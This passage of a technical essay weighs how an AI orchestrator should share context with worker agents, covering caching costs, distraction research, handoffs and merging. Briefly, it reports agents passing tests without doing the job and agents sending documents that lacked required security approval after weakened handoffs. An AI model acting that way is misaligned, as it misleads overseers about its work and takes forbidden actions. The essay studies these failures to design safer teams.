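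Timing also favors the flat context. If each of the ten workers asks a question about every ten minutes, the orchestrator answers roughly one a minute. With a flat context, it rereads the same cached text for each answer, which restarts the text's five-minute lifetime. With focused contexts, each worker's history sits unused for ten minutes and expires. The focused run then gets no discount and costs $12.24, three times as much as the cached flat run. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache at $16 per million tokens cached, which brings the focused run down to $3.53. OpenAI's recent models keep cached text for at least 30 minutes by default, so the workers' histories wouldn't expire at this pace.

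A context must have at least 512 tokens to be cached on Fable 5.2 and at least 1,024 on OpenAI's recent models. In Patel's first experiments, the average focused context would have been too short to cache under OpenAI's minimum, while the average flat context would have been just long enough.

Trimming a history can also undo the savings from caching. If the context builder drops the oldest exchange whenever a new one arrives, the text after the task description changes at every call, and the model has to process the rest of the history again. Letting the history grow for a while and then removing several exchanges at once reduces this reprocessing. OpenAI similarly warns that summarizing or cutting earlier messages can reset the cache.

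Measured savings are smaller than those in the table. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested four models on research questions that required repeated web searches, with 40 sessions per model for each caching method. The best method for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%, and the first words of a reply arrived 6% to 31% sooner. The tests used single agents with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and caching those instructions accounted for most of the saving. Cached text for these models was priced at a tenth of the input price or more, so the newer discounts should save more.

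Even with caching, the orchestrator with a flat context has to find the relevant decision among 115,000 tokens in its last call. Cached tokens also count toward the long-prompt thresholds, so Haiku 5.5's higher rates apply in the last three rounds even if nearly all the text comes from the cache.

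## Testing whether separate histories improve steering

With caching, a flat context can cost as little as a third more than a focused one, so the case for separate histories depends largely on whether they improve answers. Separate histories improved answers by 17 to 69 percentage points in Patel's experiments. That is a very large effect for prompts of at most about ten pages, and some of it may come from how he built the flat prompt.

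### Experiments with scripted workers

Patel ran 200 trials in four phases. A trial is one complete run of a team, and each scenario had ten trials with a focused context and ten with a flat one. The first phase (60 trials) varied the number of workers, the second (60) varied how much their tasks had in common, and the third (40) gave each worker more questions to ask. In these three phases, the workers were scripts that asked prepared questions at fixed points, and the orchestrator was MiniMax-M2.7. The fourth phase (40) used language models as workers.

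For the scripted workers, a program searched each answer for keywords. An answer counted as correct if it contained a keyword expected for that question, and as contaminated if it contained vocabulary from another worker's task, so an answer could be both.

| Team | Workers | Requests per worker | Accuracy, focused | Accuracy, flat | Contamination, focused | Contamination, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
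| Mixed tasks | 3 | 5 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 56.7% |
| Mixed tasks | 5 | about 3 | 96.7% | 38.7% | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Mixed tasks | 10 | about 3 | 90.0% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 29.3% |
| Similar tasks | 3 | 4 | 90.2% | 52.5% | 0.8% | 44.2% |
| Dissimilar tasks | 5 | 4 | 96.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| Interdependent tasks | 5 | 3 | 94.0% | 56.7% | 7.3% | 28.7% |
| Many requests | 5 | 8 | 94.0% | 34.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
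| Many requests | 3 | 15 | 98.4% | 44.2% | 0.9% | 51.6% |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for these gaps, because the probability of such a large difference arising by luck was below 0.0001 in every scenario. Patel reports wide error margins for the mixed teams of five and ten and labels them standard errors, but they fit his test statistics only if they are standard deviations. If so, those averages are about three times as precise as they appear.

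The first row should list five requests per worker, not Patel's figure of about three, because the scenario has 15 requests for three workers. Going from three workers to five therefore also reduces the number of requests per worker, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size. In Patel's comparison with the team that made 15 requests per worker, the number per worker triples rather than quintuples.

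The interdependent team was meant to be a hard case for the focused context, because some workers built on what others had produced. The focused orchestrator still scored 37 points higher, and Patel concludes that seeing every history did not help the flat orchestrator. It may have helped somewhat, because flat accuracy was 56.7% for this team but 38.7% for the mixed team of five, which had a similar number of requests and amount of text. The other histories may have held useful information, or the shared vocabulary may have made it easier to hit a keyword by accident.

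Keyword scoring could also favor the focused context. Patel writes that in a focused context the "correct-answer vocabulary dominates the context by construction", so an orchestrator that merely repeats words it has just read is more likely to score a point, even if its decision is poor. To check for such errors, Patel had a language model judge some of the answers and compared its verdicts with the program's. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.956 for the second phase, and 0.933 and 0.886 for the two scenarios of the third. These values are high enough to rule out keyword errors as the main cause of the gaps in those phases, but the check did not cover the first phase, which includes the ten-worker team with the largest gap.

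### Experiments with real agents

In the fourth phase, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the scripts and also served as the orchestrator. Each worker had to ask about three set topics but worded its own questions. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini both judged every answer against a description of the right decision.

| Workers | Judge | Accuracy, focused | Accuracy, flat | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
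| 3 | Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 62.6% | 17.2 |
| 3 | GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 67.7% | 17.7 |
| 5 | Haiku 4.5 | 83.7% | 63.3% | 20.4 |
| 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 89.7% | 68.2% | 21.5 |

This is the best evidence in the study that separate histories help. The questions were realistic, the scoring did not depend on keywords, and the judges agreed closely on the size of the difference, although GPT-4o-mini scored both sides more leniently. The advantage was less than half of that measured with scripted teams of the same size.

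The focused orchestrator's lead over the flat one grew from 17.2 points with three workers to 20.4 with five because its own accuracy rose by 3.9 points. The flat orchestrator did no worse with the larger team. Patel takes the wider gap as confirmation that separate histories matter more in larger teams, but a focused context has no obvious reason to work better when the registry gets longer. A likelier cause is that the two added workers, one writing graph-search code and one surveying reinforcement learning, asked easier questions. If so, those questions may also have hidden a small decline in the flat orchestrator's accuracy. Comparing accuracy on only the original three workers' questions would show whether they did.

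The increase of 3.2 points is small compared with its standard error, which Patel's p-values imply is roughly 7 points. His real-agent trials therefore support an advantage of about 20 points for small teams but provide almost no information about how that advantage changes with team size. With scripted workers, flat accuracy fell by 21 points between three workers and five, but the real-agent trials showed no similar drop. The model, question wording and scoring all changed between the two sets of trials, so any of them could explain the difference.

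### How much contamination explains

Patel's explanation is that the flat orchestrator works material from the wrong task into its answer. The contamination figures fit this explanation for small teams but not for teams of ten workers, where 21.0% of flat answers contained the right worker's keywords and 29.3% contained another worker's. At least 49.7% therefore contained neither, so contamination that the program could detect does not explain what went wrong with them. These answers may have been vague, cut short, or correct in words the program did not look for. Patel's logs record the full context of each trial, so reading a few dozen of these answers would probably show what happened.

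As the mixed teams grew from three workers to ten, flat accuracy fell from 60% to 21%. Contamination also fell, from 57% to 29%, although we would expect it to rise if it were causing the drop in accuracy.

Flat accuracy in these teams is close to two divided by the number of workers, or 67%, 40% and 20% for three, five and ten workers. An orchestrator that was often unsure whose question it was answering might produce this pattern. But it should also have given more answers that belonged to other workers as the team grew, and it gave fewer. The pattern is therefore a reason to examine the prompt, but it doesn't establish that this confusion caused the errors.

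The contamination measure stopped being useful with real agents. It counts any answer that names another worker, and it flagged 59.9% of focused answers with three workers and 40.3% with five, compared with 95.8% of flat answers in both cases. Patel attributes the high focused figures to Haiku mentioning other workers from the registry to put its advice in context, as in "unlike a2's retrieval task", and treats these mentions as harmless. That is reasonable, but some of the mentions in flat answers will have been equally harmless. Without a count of those, the 95.8% doesn't show that other workers' material changed the decisions.

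### More workers or more text

Even the flat orchestrator's longest contexts filled only about 3% of the model's window on average, so it did not run out of room. The results suggest that the number of separate tasks in the context affects accuracy more than its length does, though the comparisons are rough because the scenarios used different questions. Accuracy was 44.2% with the longest contexts, which came from the team of three with 15 requests per worker. It was only 21.0% with the team of ten, which had less than half as much text. In teams of five, going from about three requests per worker to eight tripled the text but lowered accuracy by only four points.

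Research on attention offers a reason. When a model produces its next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights determine how much each one contributes. The share of attention that goes to the relevant passage is:

share = w* ÷ (w* + sum of all other weights)

Here w* is the weight of the relevant passage. Each weight rises exponentially with a score for how well the text matches the model's query. Suppose the passage has a weight of 100 and is surrounded by 1,000 unrelated tokens with a weight of 0.01 each. Those tokens lower its share of the total weight by only 9 percentage points, to 100 ÷ 110, or 91%. Adding two passages that look almost as relevant, with a weight of 80 each, lowers the share by another 54 points, to 100 ÷ 270, or 37%.

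Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. One of the models got at least 96% right with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence. When sentences of the same form filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same thing, while those about other things had little effect. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right at least 97% of the time without a conflicting code and 25% to 52% of the time with one or more.

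The same earlier decisions in a steering prompt could be nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on how they are labelled. Suppose the prompt asks which traversal the code writer should use, and each past decision carries the name of the worker it concerned. A decision about character encodings is then like a code for a different river in the lookup task. If the prompt only asks which option to choose, and the decisions have no names attached, the model could confuse any of them with the right answer. This is an inference from a simple lookup task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, but it is easy to test.

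A few misleading passages can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Gao, Chen and Huang filled contexts of 128,000 tokens with passages that were either irrelevant or on topic but lacking the answer. The first tenth of the on-topic passages caused 58% of one 7-billion-parameter model's total loss in accuracy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used 50 distractors throughout and varied how many were easy to confuse with the correct item. Accuracy fell from 100% with none to 67% with one and 33% with two, although each figure comes from only 15 trials.

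Patel's mixed teams show a similar curve. The flat orchestrator fell 37 points behind the focused one with two additional workers, 58 points behind with four, and 69 points behind with nine. If this is the same effect, removing half of the other workers' histories would recover little of the difference, and a builder should either label those histories well or leave them out altogether.

Length alone may still do some harm. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that scores on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks fell by 14% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. Scores still fell when the evidence came directly before the question. Part of the paper's argument relies on hiding the extra text from the model while keeping its positions, and Liu found that hiding text in this way can itself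 cause the loss. In the lookup task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. But Liu also found that blank space lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so length probably matters more for reasoning than for lookup, and steering involves both.

### Irrelevant text and stronger models

MiniMax-M2.7 and Haiku 4.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so better models may not need the same protection. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it includes Haiku 4.5. In one test, the prompts contained short facts about people and objects hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of prose from books. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length by removing only the book prose.

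| Model | Full prompt | Irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The two weaker models improved clearly, while the two stronger ones hardly changed. Haiku gained 8 points here from a cut of possibly many thousands of tokens, but 17 to 20 points in Patel's trials from a cut of only 700 to 1,500. Either other workers' histories are much more distracting than pages of a book, which the research on rivals makes plausible, or something else about the flat prompt caused errors.

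Removing text sometimes lowered scores. In a test built from long conversations with repeated requests, Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points when Arjmandi removed only the unrelated turns. Cutting text from the middle of the prompt without checking its relevance lowered GPT-5.5's score by 61 points on the test in the table. Using a focused context means dropping whole histories without checking them, on the assumption that they don't matter to the question.

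Other results are less reassuring about strong models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting material to eleven sets of tasks and tested seven reasoning models. An unrelated chat history, roughly the closest match to another worker's record, lowered the average score by 16% to 29%. Text written to mislead lowered it by 30% to 81%. With an unrelated chat history, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 2.4 points on two sets of questions that required combining several documents, but its score on a customer-service task with tools fell from 74.8% to 40.0%. An orchestrator that only answers questions may be less affected by such material than one that also acts. Lee and colleagues tried changing the prompt to counter the distraction in two smaller models, but found no consistent improvement.

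*Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) reports that when a single session of the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash handled several tasks, a warning not to modify code during one task could block an edit that another required.

Recent models' scores drop fairly little at much greater context lengths. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% on reasoning about networks whether the context had 200,000 tokens or 922,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant but is large enough to matter if it is real. The type of distracting text made little difference. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026) tests memory for how a speaker sounded, using 3, 5 and 10 distracting sessions, the same numbers as Patel's mixed teams. Opus 4.8 went from 59% to 56% to 53%, and GPT-5.5 from 44% to 48% to 45%. These figures come from single runs on a very different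 task, but the changes are far smaller than a fall from 60% to 21%.

Resistance to distraction depends on training as well as size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut the model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, but by only 10% after training on examples that contained such documents. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found a similar benefit on school mathematics problems. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found all of them less reliable on longer inputs, but those models are now several generations old. Chroma also sells a database for retrieving short passages, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

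Based on this research, separate histories are likely to help small models, and to help any model when the workers' tasks are similar. The research gives little reason to expect a strong model to lose 40 points or more because of a few thousand tokens of clearly labelled text.

### Comparisons the experiments lack

Patel concludes that the content of the context is the dominant influence on steering accuracy, "not model size, not topology, not memory compression". He did not vary any of these three while holding the rest constant, so he cannot rank them. He compared one focused prompt with one flat prompt. At least three other comparisons would have been informative.

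The simplest alternative to separate histories is a better flat prompt. It would label each worker's history with that worker's name, put the asking worker's history last, and end with the question, the asking worker's name and an instruction to answer only for that worker. Patel's request format includes the worker's name, but the name can only help if it appears beside the question and matches the label on the right history. If this prompt closed most of the gap with separate histories, the problem would be layout, and a builder could keep the full record in the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator could also restate the asking worker's task and past decisions before it answers. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* recommends this kind of recitation to turn a long-context task into a short-context one.

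Moving a history to the end would lose much of the caching discount, so the software should leave the record as it is and append a second copy of the asking worker's history. In the example run of ten workers with 20 questions each, the copies total 1.35 million tokens. The developer pays full price for these, which raises the cost of the cached flat run on Fable 5.2 from about $4 to about $15. Adding a line that names the worker and restates the question costs almost nothing, so it is worth trying first.

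The second missing comparison is retrieval, in which software searches all the histories and gives the orchestrator only the passages that seem relevant. How well this works depends heavily on the search. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the Right Episode*, tested it on long conversations that mixed many topics, with multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on something mentioned much earlier. With 128,000 tokens of conversation, GPT-4o-mini got these results:

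| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 29.8% |
| Fixed-length passages from a standard search | 27.1% |
| Passages from a carefully tuned search | 56.2% |
| Complete episodes | 73.8% |

Guessing would give 25%, so giving the model the whole conversation or the standard search results was nearly useless. The standard search usually missed the decisive part, or returned a sentence without the neighboring one that gave it force. Stronger models needed less help. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87.2% right from a conversation of about a million tokens and 96.5% from selected episodes, where an episode is the full stretch of conversation that establishes a rule or decision. *UNREAL* (2026) likewise found that models did better with selected passages than with the full text. It also found that wrong passages returned by a search distract models more than random ones do.

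An orchestrator's task is simpler than that of Feng and colleagues' system because its software already has a record of which exchanges belong to which worker. A focused context is in effect retrieval by worker name, returning that worker's complete history and nothing from other workers, however relevant. It remains an open question whether adding a few retrieved episodes from the other histories would improve steering more than a focused context alone, particularly for interdependent teams.

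Nobody has run Patel's scenarios with a leading model as the orchestrator. He lists this as future work, along with testing real agents in teams of ten and with many requests per worker. Given Arjmandi's results, the comparison with a leading model is the most likely to change the conclusion.

### Replaying logged requests

A builder whose orchestrator keeps full logs can make all of these comparisons without Patel's scenarios, because the logs record each steering request and the state of every worker's history at that moment. For each request, software rebuilds the context in each arrangement, sends it to the same model with the same settings, and stores the answers. *POIROT* (2026), a study of how to trace failures in teams of agents, used a similar method. It reran only the final vote of archived runs with different contexts, so that each version shared the same earlier material.

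The new answers should not enter the later histories. Otherwise, after the first different answer, the builder would be comparing the arrangements on different questions. With this rule, the test measures how often each arrangement gets a single decision wrong, but not how errors build up over a run.

Four arrangements are enough to start with: focused, flat as the system now builds it, flat with labels and the asking worker's history last, and focused with a few retrieved episodes. Sending each question with only the worker's task description also helps, because it identifies requests that the model can answer correctly without a history. Those requests make every arrangement look better than it is.

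To measure the effect of N, the builder takes one request and adds the histories of 0, 2, 4 or 9 other workers. Because the request stays the same, differences in difficulty cannot distort the result as they may have in Patel's trials with real agents. To measure the effect of D, the builder keeps five workers and the asking worker's complete history, and includes 3, 8 or 15 past exchanges from each of the others. A further version replaces the other workers' histories with neutral text of the same length. If accuracy recovers, the content of those histories was the problem, and if not, their length was.

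The scorer should know how the project turned out and, before seeing any answers, write down which decisions would have been acceptable for each request. The scorer then reads the answers in random order, without knowing which arrangement produced them. Answers from the flat arrangement may be recognizable because they mention other workers, so software should first replace all the workers' names with neutral ones. The scorer marks whether the decision is acceptable and, separately, whether the answer tells the worker to do something that belongs to another task, not counting passing comparisons. If a language model does the scoring, it should come from a different developer than the orchestrator, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts in every arrangement.

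Requests that depend on another worker's output need a separate tally, because a focused context may do worse on them. If these requests are rare in the log, an overall average would hide the worse results.

Because both arrangements answer the same n requests, only the requests on which they differ are informative. Let b be the number that only the focused context got right, and c the number that only the flat context got right:

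difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose that of 200 requests, 30 were right only with the focused context and 12 only with the flat one. The focused context is then ahead by 9 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. Requests from the same run tend to resemble each other, which makes the true interval wider, so it is better to draw the 200 requests from 20 runs than from two.

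Replaying all 200 calls of the example run in both the flat and the focused arrangement would cost about $120 in input on Fable 5.2 without caching. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many requests. The extra requests may be worth paying for if the labelled flat prompt performs almost as well as the best arrangement, because it still shows the orchestrator what the other workers have decided.

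## Deciding what the orchestrator and workers share

A focused context determines what the orchestrator reads when it answers a question. Text also passes to the workers and between them, so a builder also has to decide what a worker is told at the start, what it reports back, what it sees of the other workers, and where the team stores facts that several workers need.

### What a worker learns at the start

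An orchestrator can have information a worker needs and fail to pass it on. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), orchestrators collected the requirements for AI tools and delegated the programming to a worker that saw only their messages. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but left it out of every message. The problem was most common in tools for compliance review, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

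Copying everything into every task description causes other problems. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 commercial models 110 planning problems. Each problem listed two to six workers and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information, and the model had to give every worker exactly the pieces it needed. On average, models got 17.2% of the answers entirely right, and the best, GPT-5.5, got 62.0%. When models only had to assign the pieces, they misplaced about two per problem. Some of these mistakes do more than waste tokens; for example, a programmer who receives the reviewer's private tests can write code that passes them without doing the job. The models also left out background that several workers needed, in 12% to 45% of cases depending on the role and the team's layout. Sun and colleagues scored only the task descriptions, so the effect of these errors on finished work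 is unknown.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the context a worker receives affects results. It used 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. A worker received an instruction alone, the instruction with the orchestrator's full context, or the instruction with only the parts of that context the orchestrator selected. The model, tools and standing instructions stayed the same.

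| What the worker received | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | Total solved | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 86% |
| Full context | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) | 84% |
| Selected context | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) | 96% |

The task counts are calculated from the percentages published for each level, and two of the three published averages don't match them. By these counts, the system solved four more tasks with the selected context than with either alternative. Even if it solved every task it had solved with the alternative, plus four more, a gap that large would arise by chance one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but weak.

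The workers in this system also ran one after another, so the selected context mostly described earlier attempts. In one task, the workers had to count how many of twelve zodiac figures in a museum exhibition had a visible hand. The orchestrator sent the first worker to the wrong catalogue numbers and told the second not to use them. The fifth worker ran out of time but noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. The tenth attempt produced the right answer, 11. Findings and dead ends like these are worth including in a task description, and the next worker can use them without the earlier workers' transcripts.

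Workers also need to be given any standing guidance. Garg assumed that his workers would follow the coding and design guidance he had loaded into the orchestrator's session, but they didn't receive it. He considered approving every assignment himself, but expected that he would soon be approving them without reading them. His orchestrator now names the relevant guidance file in each task description, and the worker opens it.

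### What a worker reports back

A report can be far too long. Garg's orchestrator, for example, fetched transcripts that were much longer than it needed for two status checks. When he asked it to review the session, it ranked these fetches as more wasteful than all the work its four workers had duplicated. Garg treats this ranking as an estimate, not a measurement. The evidence comes from one session with one model, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

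Short reports lose information, particularly when each one builds on the last. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds for four of the models, and after two and a half or three rounds for the other two.

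Liu let the writer of each note read the complete record of earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Asking the writer to revise the previous note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. The length of the note was not the main problem, although a longer note also helped a good deal. With 1,500 characters, Sol's average score in these games rose from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5, close to its 4.24 with the full history.

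Games that Sol could solve within two rounds lost almost nothing in the chain. A worker with a finished result can therefore report it briefly, but in the middle of an investigation it may be unclear which observations will matter. If the orchestrator keeps a running summary of an unfinished investigation, it should rewrite the summary from the record each time instead of updating the old one. Liu's games are artificial, so the size of the loss may differ in programming or research.

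The amount of handoff loss a team can accept depends on how badly a single agent with a long context would do. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their example, an agent checks a ledger, and its chance of an error rises from about 1% on the first transaction to 5% by the 22nd as its context grows. It gets all of the first 20 right 57% of the time. Four agents that check five transactions each succeed 71% of the time if every handoff has a 2% risk of failure, but only 55% if the risk is 10%. In a test with one model, Anchan and Sen measured the losses from long contexts and from handoffs, and correctly predicted that splitting the work among agents taking five steps each would beat using a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps.

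A summary can also mention a problem without making clear that work must stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that needs security approval before anyone sends it. A reviewer reports that the approval is missing, the handoff calls it a formality, and the next agent sends the document. Sun and colleagues added four items to 64 damaged handoffs: whether to stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It rose to 7.0% when they left out the instruction to stop, but stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other items.

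These rates don't show how often ordinary teams make the mistake, because many of the handoffs were designed to weaken the warning and the receiving agents had instructions not to stop for mere caveats. But the four items take only a few lines, so a builder loses little by requiring them.

A worker's claim to have finished also needs checking. In *AOrchestra*, workers on programming tasks report a status of "done" or "partial". On command-line tasks they also list the steps that worked and the attempts that failed. A separate model call compares the full record with the original task and lists what is complete and what remains. Before submitting the result, the orchestrator is instructed to check whether the worker tested every requirement, including unusual cases.

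### What workers see of one another

Workers may make incompatible changes if they can't see one another's work, but letting them see everything recreates a flat context. Tian and colleagues compared five arrangements between these extremes on 150 episodes, each mixing several tasks with follow-up questions, status checks, chatter or duplicate alerts. Of these episodes, 45 involved office work, 55 involved coding and 50 combined the two. All the arrangements in the table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the same tools. Programs checked the final state of the files and databases.

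| Arrangement | Episodes passed | Tokens per episode | Time to answer a status check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat session | 66.0% | 2.44 million | 28.3 s |
| One session that can start helpers | 68.7% | 2.77 million | 38.2 s |
| Agent team with a shared board and mailbox | 60.0% | 3.80 million | 42.0 s |
| Router with isolated workers | 72.0% | 6.36 million | 11.9 s |
| ClonAct | 74.7% | 3.45 million | 7.3 s |

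Over all 150 episodes, the flat session passed 99 (66.0%) and the agent team passed 90 (60.0%). The paper's text appears to contradict these scores because it gives "54.0% overall" for the flat session and then describes the team, at 60.0%, as worse. The 54.0% covers only the 50 combined episodes.

The router is an orchestrator that reads every incoming message and writes tasks for workers in separate contexts. ClonAct, Tian and colleagues' own system, uses a small classifier to assign each message to a context, and the agent that discussed a task with the user also carries it out. ClonAct's lead of 2.7 points over the router could easily be chance, but the differences in tokens and delay are large.

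In 12 of the episodes, the user asked for a report and told the agents not to modify any code for it, but another task required code changes. The flat session passed four of these episodes, the agent team five, the router eight and ClonAct eleven. Tian and colleagues attribute the flat session's failures to the restriction spreading from one task to the other. However, the blocked edit they trace step by step comes from the router, which also applied the restriction to the coding task, so its worker changed no files. Separate worker contexts did not help in that case because the orchestrator had already mixed up the tasks. Every restriction should therefore be stated together with the task it applies to.

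The router used 2.6 times as many tokens as the flat session because it responded to each event and kept rereading its own growing record. With caching, it cost 2.4 times as much. But it could answer a status check while its workers were busy, whereas the flat session often had to finish a long step first. The agent team was even slower, and its board and mailbox did not improve its score. More communication between workers therefore does not necessarily help, and in Patel's tests even interdependent workers got better answers from a focused orchestrator.

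Rewriting a request for another agent can lose details too. When the smaller GPT-6 Luna ran the router, it dropped recipients and dates from users' requests, and the team passed 27.8% of 90 episodes, compared with 50.0% for the flat session. Tian and colleagues also changed ClonAct so that a fresh agent took over each task from a written ticket. The number of episodes passed fell from 17 to 12 among the 22 that involved a handoff, but it also fell from 31 to 26 among the 38 others, so the handoff probably explains only part of the drop.

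### What happens when the work is merged

Isolation caused the most trouble when two workers changed the same code. Ten of the coding episodes contained a pair of features whose changes overlapped. The router's workers each edited a separate copy of the project, and the software then merged their changes. The table shows how many of the ten pairs passed in each run.

| Arrangement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
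|---|---|---|---|
| Router, each worker's copy tested separately | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Router, after merging | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Router with a trial merge | 8 | not run | not run |
| ClonAct, after merging | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Flat session | 7 | not run | not run |

Over the three runs, the router's workers passed 90% of the pairs in their own copies and 33.3% after merging. ClonAct passed 63.3%. It warns workers when they touch the same function, and it runs a trial merge, which combines the changes in a temporary copy, resolves conflicts and runs tests before the main version changes. The trial merge accounts for much of the gain, because adding it alone to the router raised the number of passes from one to eight, but Tian and colleagues ran that test only once.

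Ten pairs are very few. Running each pair three times shows how much the results vary but doesn't add new kinds of conflict, and by the paper's own test, a gap as large as the one between ClonAct and the router would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The flat session made both changes in the same files, one after the other, so it needed no merge, and it passed seven of the ten pairs. These results support testing merged work, but they don't show that two workers are better than one for overlapping changes.

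Resolving conflicts in the trial merge used only about 6% of the router team's tokens and added two minutes per episode. The trial merge did not help on ten further pairs whose changes did not overlap. Passes on those pairs fell from eight to six, a difference that may be due to chance.

Workers that share one copy of the project don't have to merge their changes, but they can disrupt each other's work. While other workers were writing in the same directory, one of Garg's workers ran a Git command that temporarily sets aside uncommitted changes. Nothing broke, but the command could have hidden their unfinished work. Garg now forbids commands that affect the whole project while several workers are active.

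ClonAct's way of sharing between workers is a good compromise. It tracks which files and functions each worker reads and changes, using ordinary code instead of a model. If one worker touches a file or function that another is changing, it gets a short warning and can look up the other's edits. It doesn't see the other's failed attempts or tool output unless it asks.

### Where to keep shared facts

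If only the orchestrator has a fact, it has to pass that fact on every time a worker needs it. A copy in every worker's context is quicker to use, but each worker then has to reread it, and the copies can go out of date. A shared file avoids most of the rereading if workers open it at the right times.

Tian and colleagues combine two of these approaches. Every ClonAct context begins with the same text, which contains the project's conventions and at most 12 facts from finished work. Each fact needs evidence, such as a passing test or a saved version of the code, and the software removes the fact if the relevant file changes. The software adds new facts only when all workers are idle, so the opening of the context stays the same and remains in the cache. Without the conventions and shared facts, the estimated pass rate fell from 81.6% to 71.6%.

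The shared text requires evidence because every worker reads it. A wrong guess there can affect every task, instead of just the one it would affect in a single worker's record. Unconfirmed findings are better kept in a separate file, with the name of the worker that made each one.

Full records should stay outside the orchestrator's context but remain accessible to it. Liu recommends keeping them and giving them to whoever writes the next summary. This uses storage but no space in the context of the agent that continues the work. In *Linglong Agent Service*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) describe a system that runs tools on several machines, and they warn that a saved file is useless if the worker's tools can't open its location. In AOrchestra's command-line tests, each worker starts in a fresh environment without anything its predecessor installed, so the report has to list the steps that worked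 for the next worker to repeat.

Ordinary files are enough for a small team if only one worker at a time can change each shared file. A larger team may need a database, and one project with 1,000 agents used one.

### Two workers changing the same function

One of Tian and colleagues' task pairs shows how to combine these choices. Jinja is a Python library for filling in text templates, and its `groupby()` function sorts items into groups, such as customers by city. One task adds a `case_sensitive` option, which controls whether "Paris" and "paris" count as different cities. The other adds a `reverse` option, which lists the groups in the opposite order. With the router, each worker changed the function and passed its own tests. The second merge then overwrote the first worker's list of options, which removed `case_sensitive`, and the tests on the main version failed.

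**Tasks that need the same knowledge should go to one worker by default.** Before assigning work, the orchestrator should list the files and functions each task will probably change. Both tasks here require understanding `groupby()` and its tests, so one worker should do both. Garg reached the same rule after two of his four workers separately studied the same part of a program. If learning the code takes L minutes, each change takes C and merging takes M, one worker needs L + 2C minutes and two working in parallel need L + C + M. Two workers are faster only if merging takes less time than making one of the changes, and both still have to learn the code.

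If the tasks are large enough to split, both workers should know the final form of the function before they start:

`groupby(..., case_sensitive=False, reverse=False)`

In each task description, the orchestrator then names the option the worker should add, says that another worker is adding the other option, and asks that any change to the agreed form go through the orchestrator.

**Fix a report format.** The same fields in every report make it easier to notice when something is missing. The second worker's report might look like this:

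| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Partial. Do not merge yet. |
| Changed | `groupby()` in `filters.py`, in the worker's own copy |
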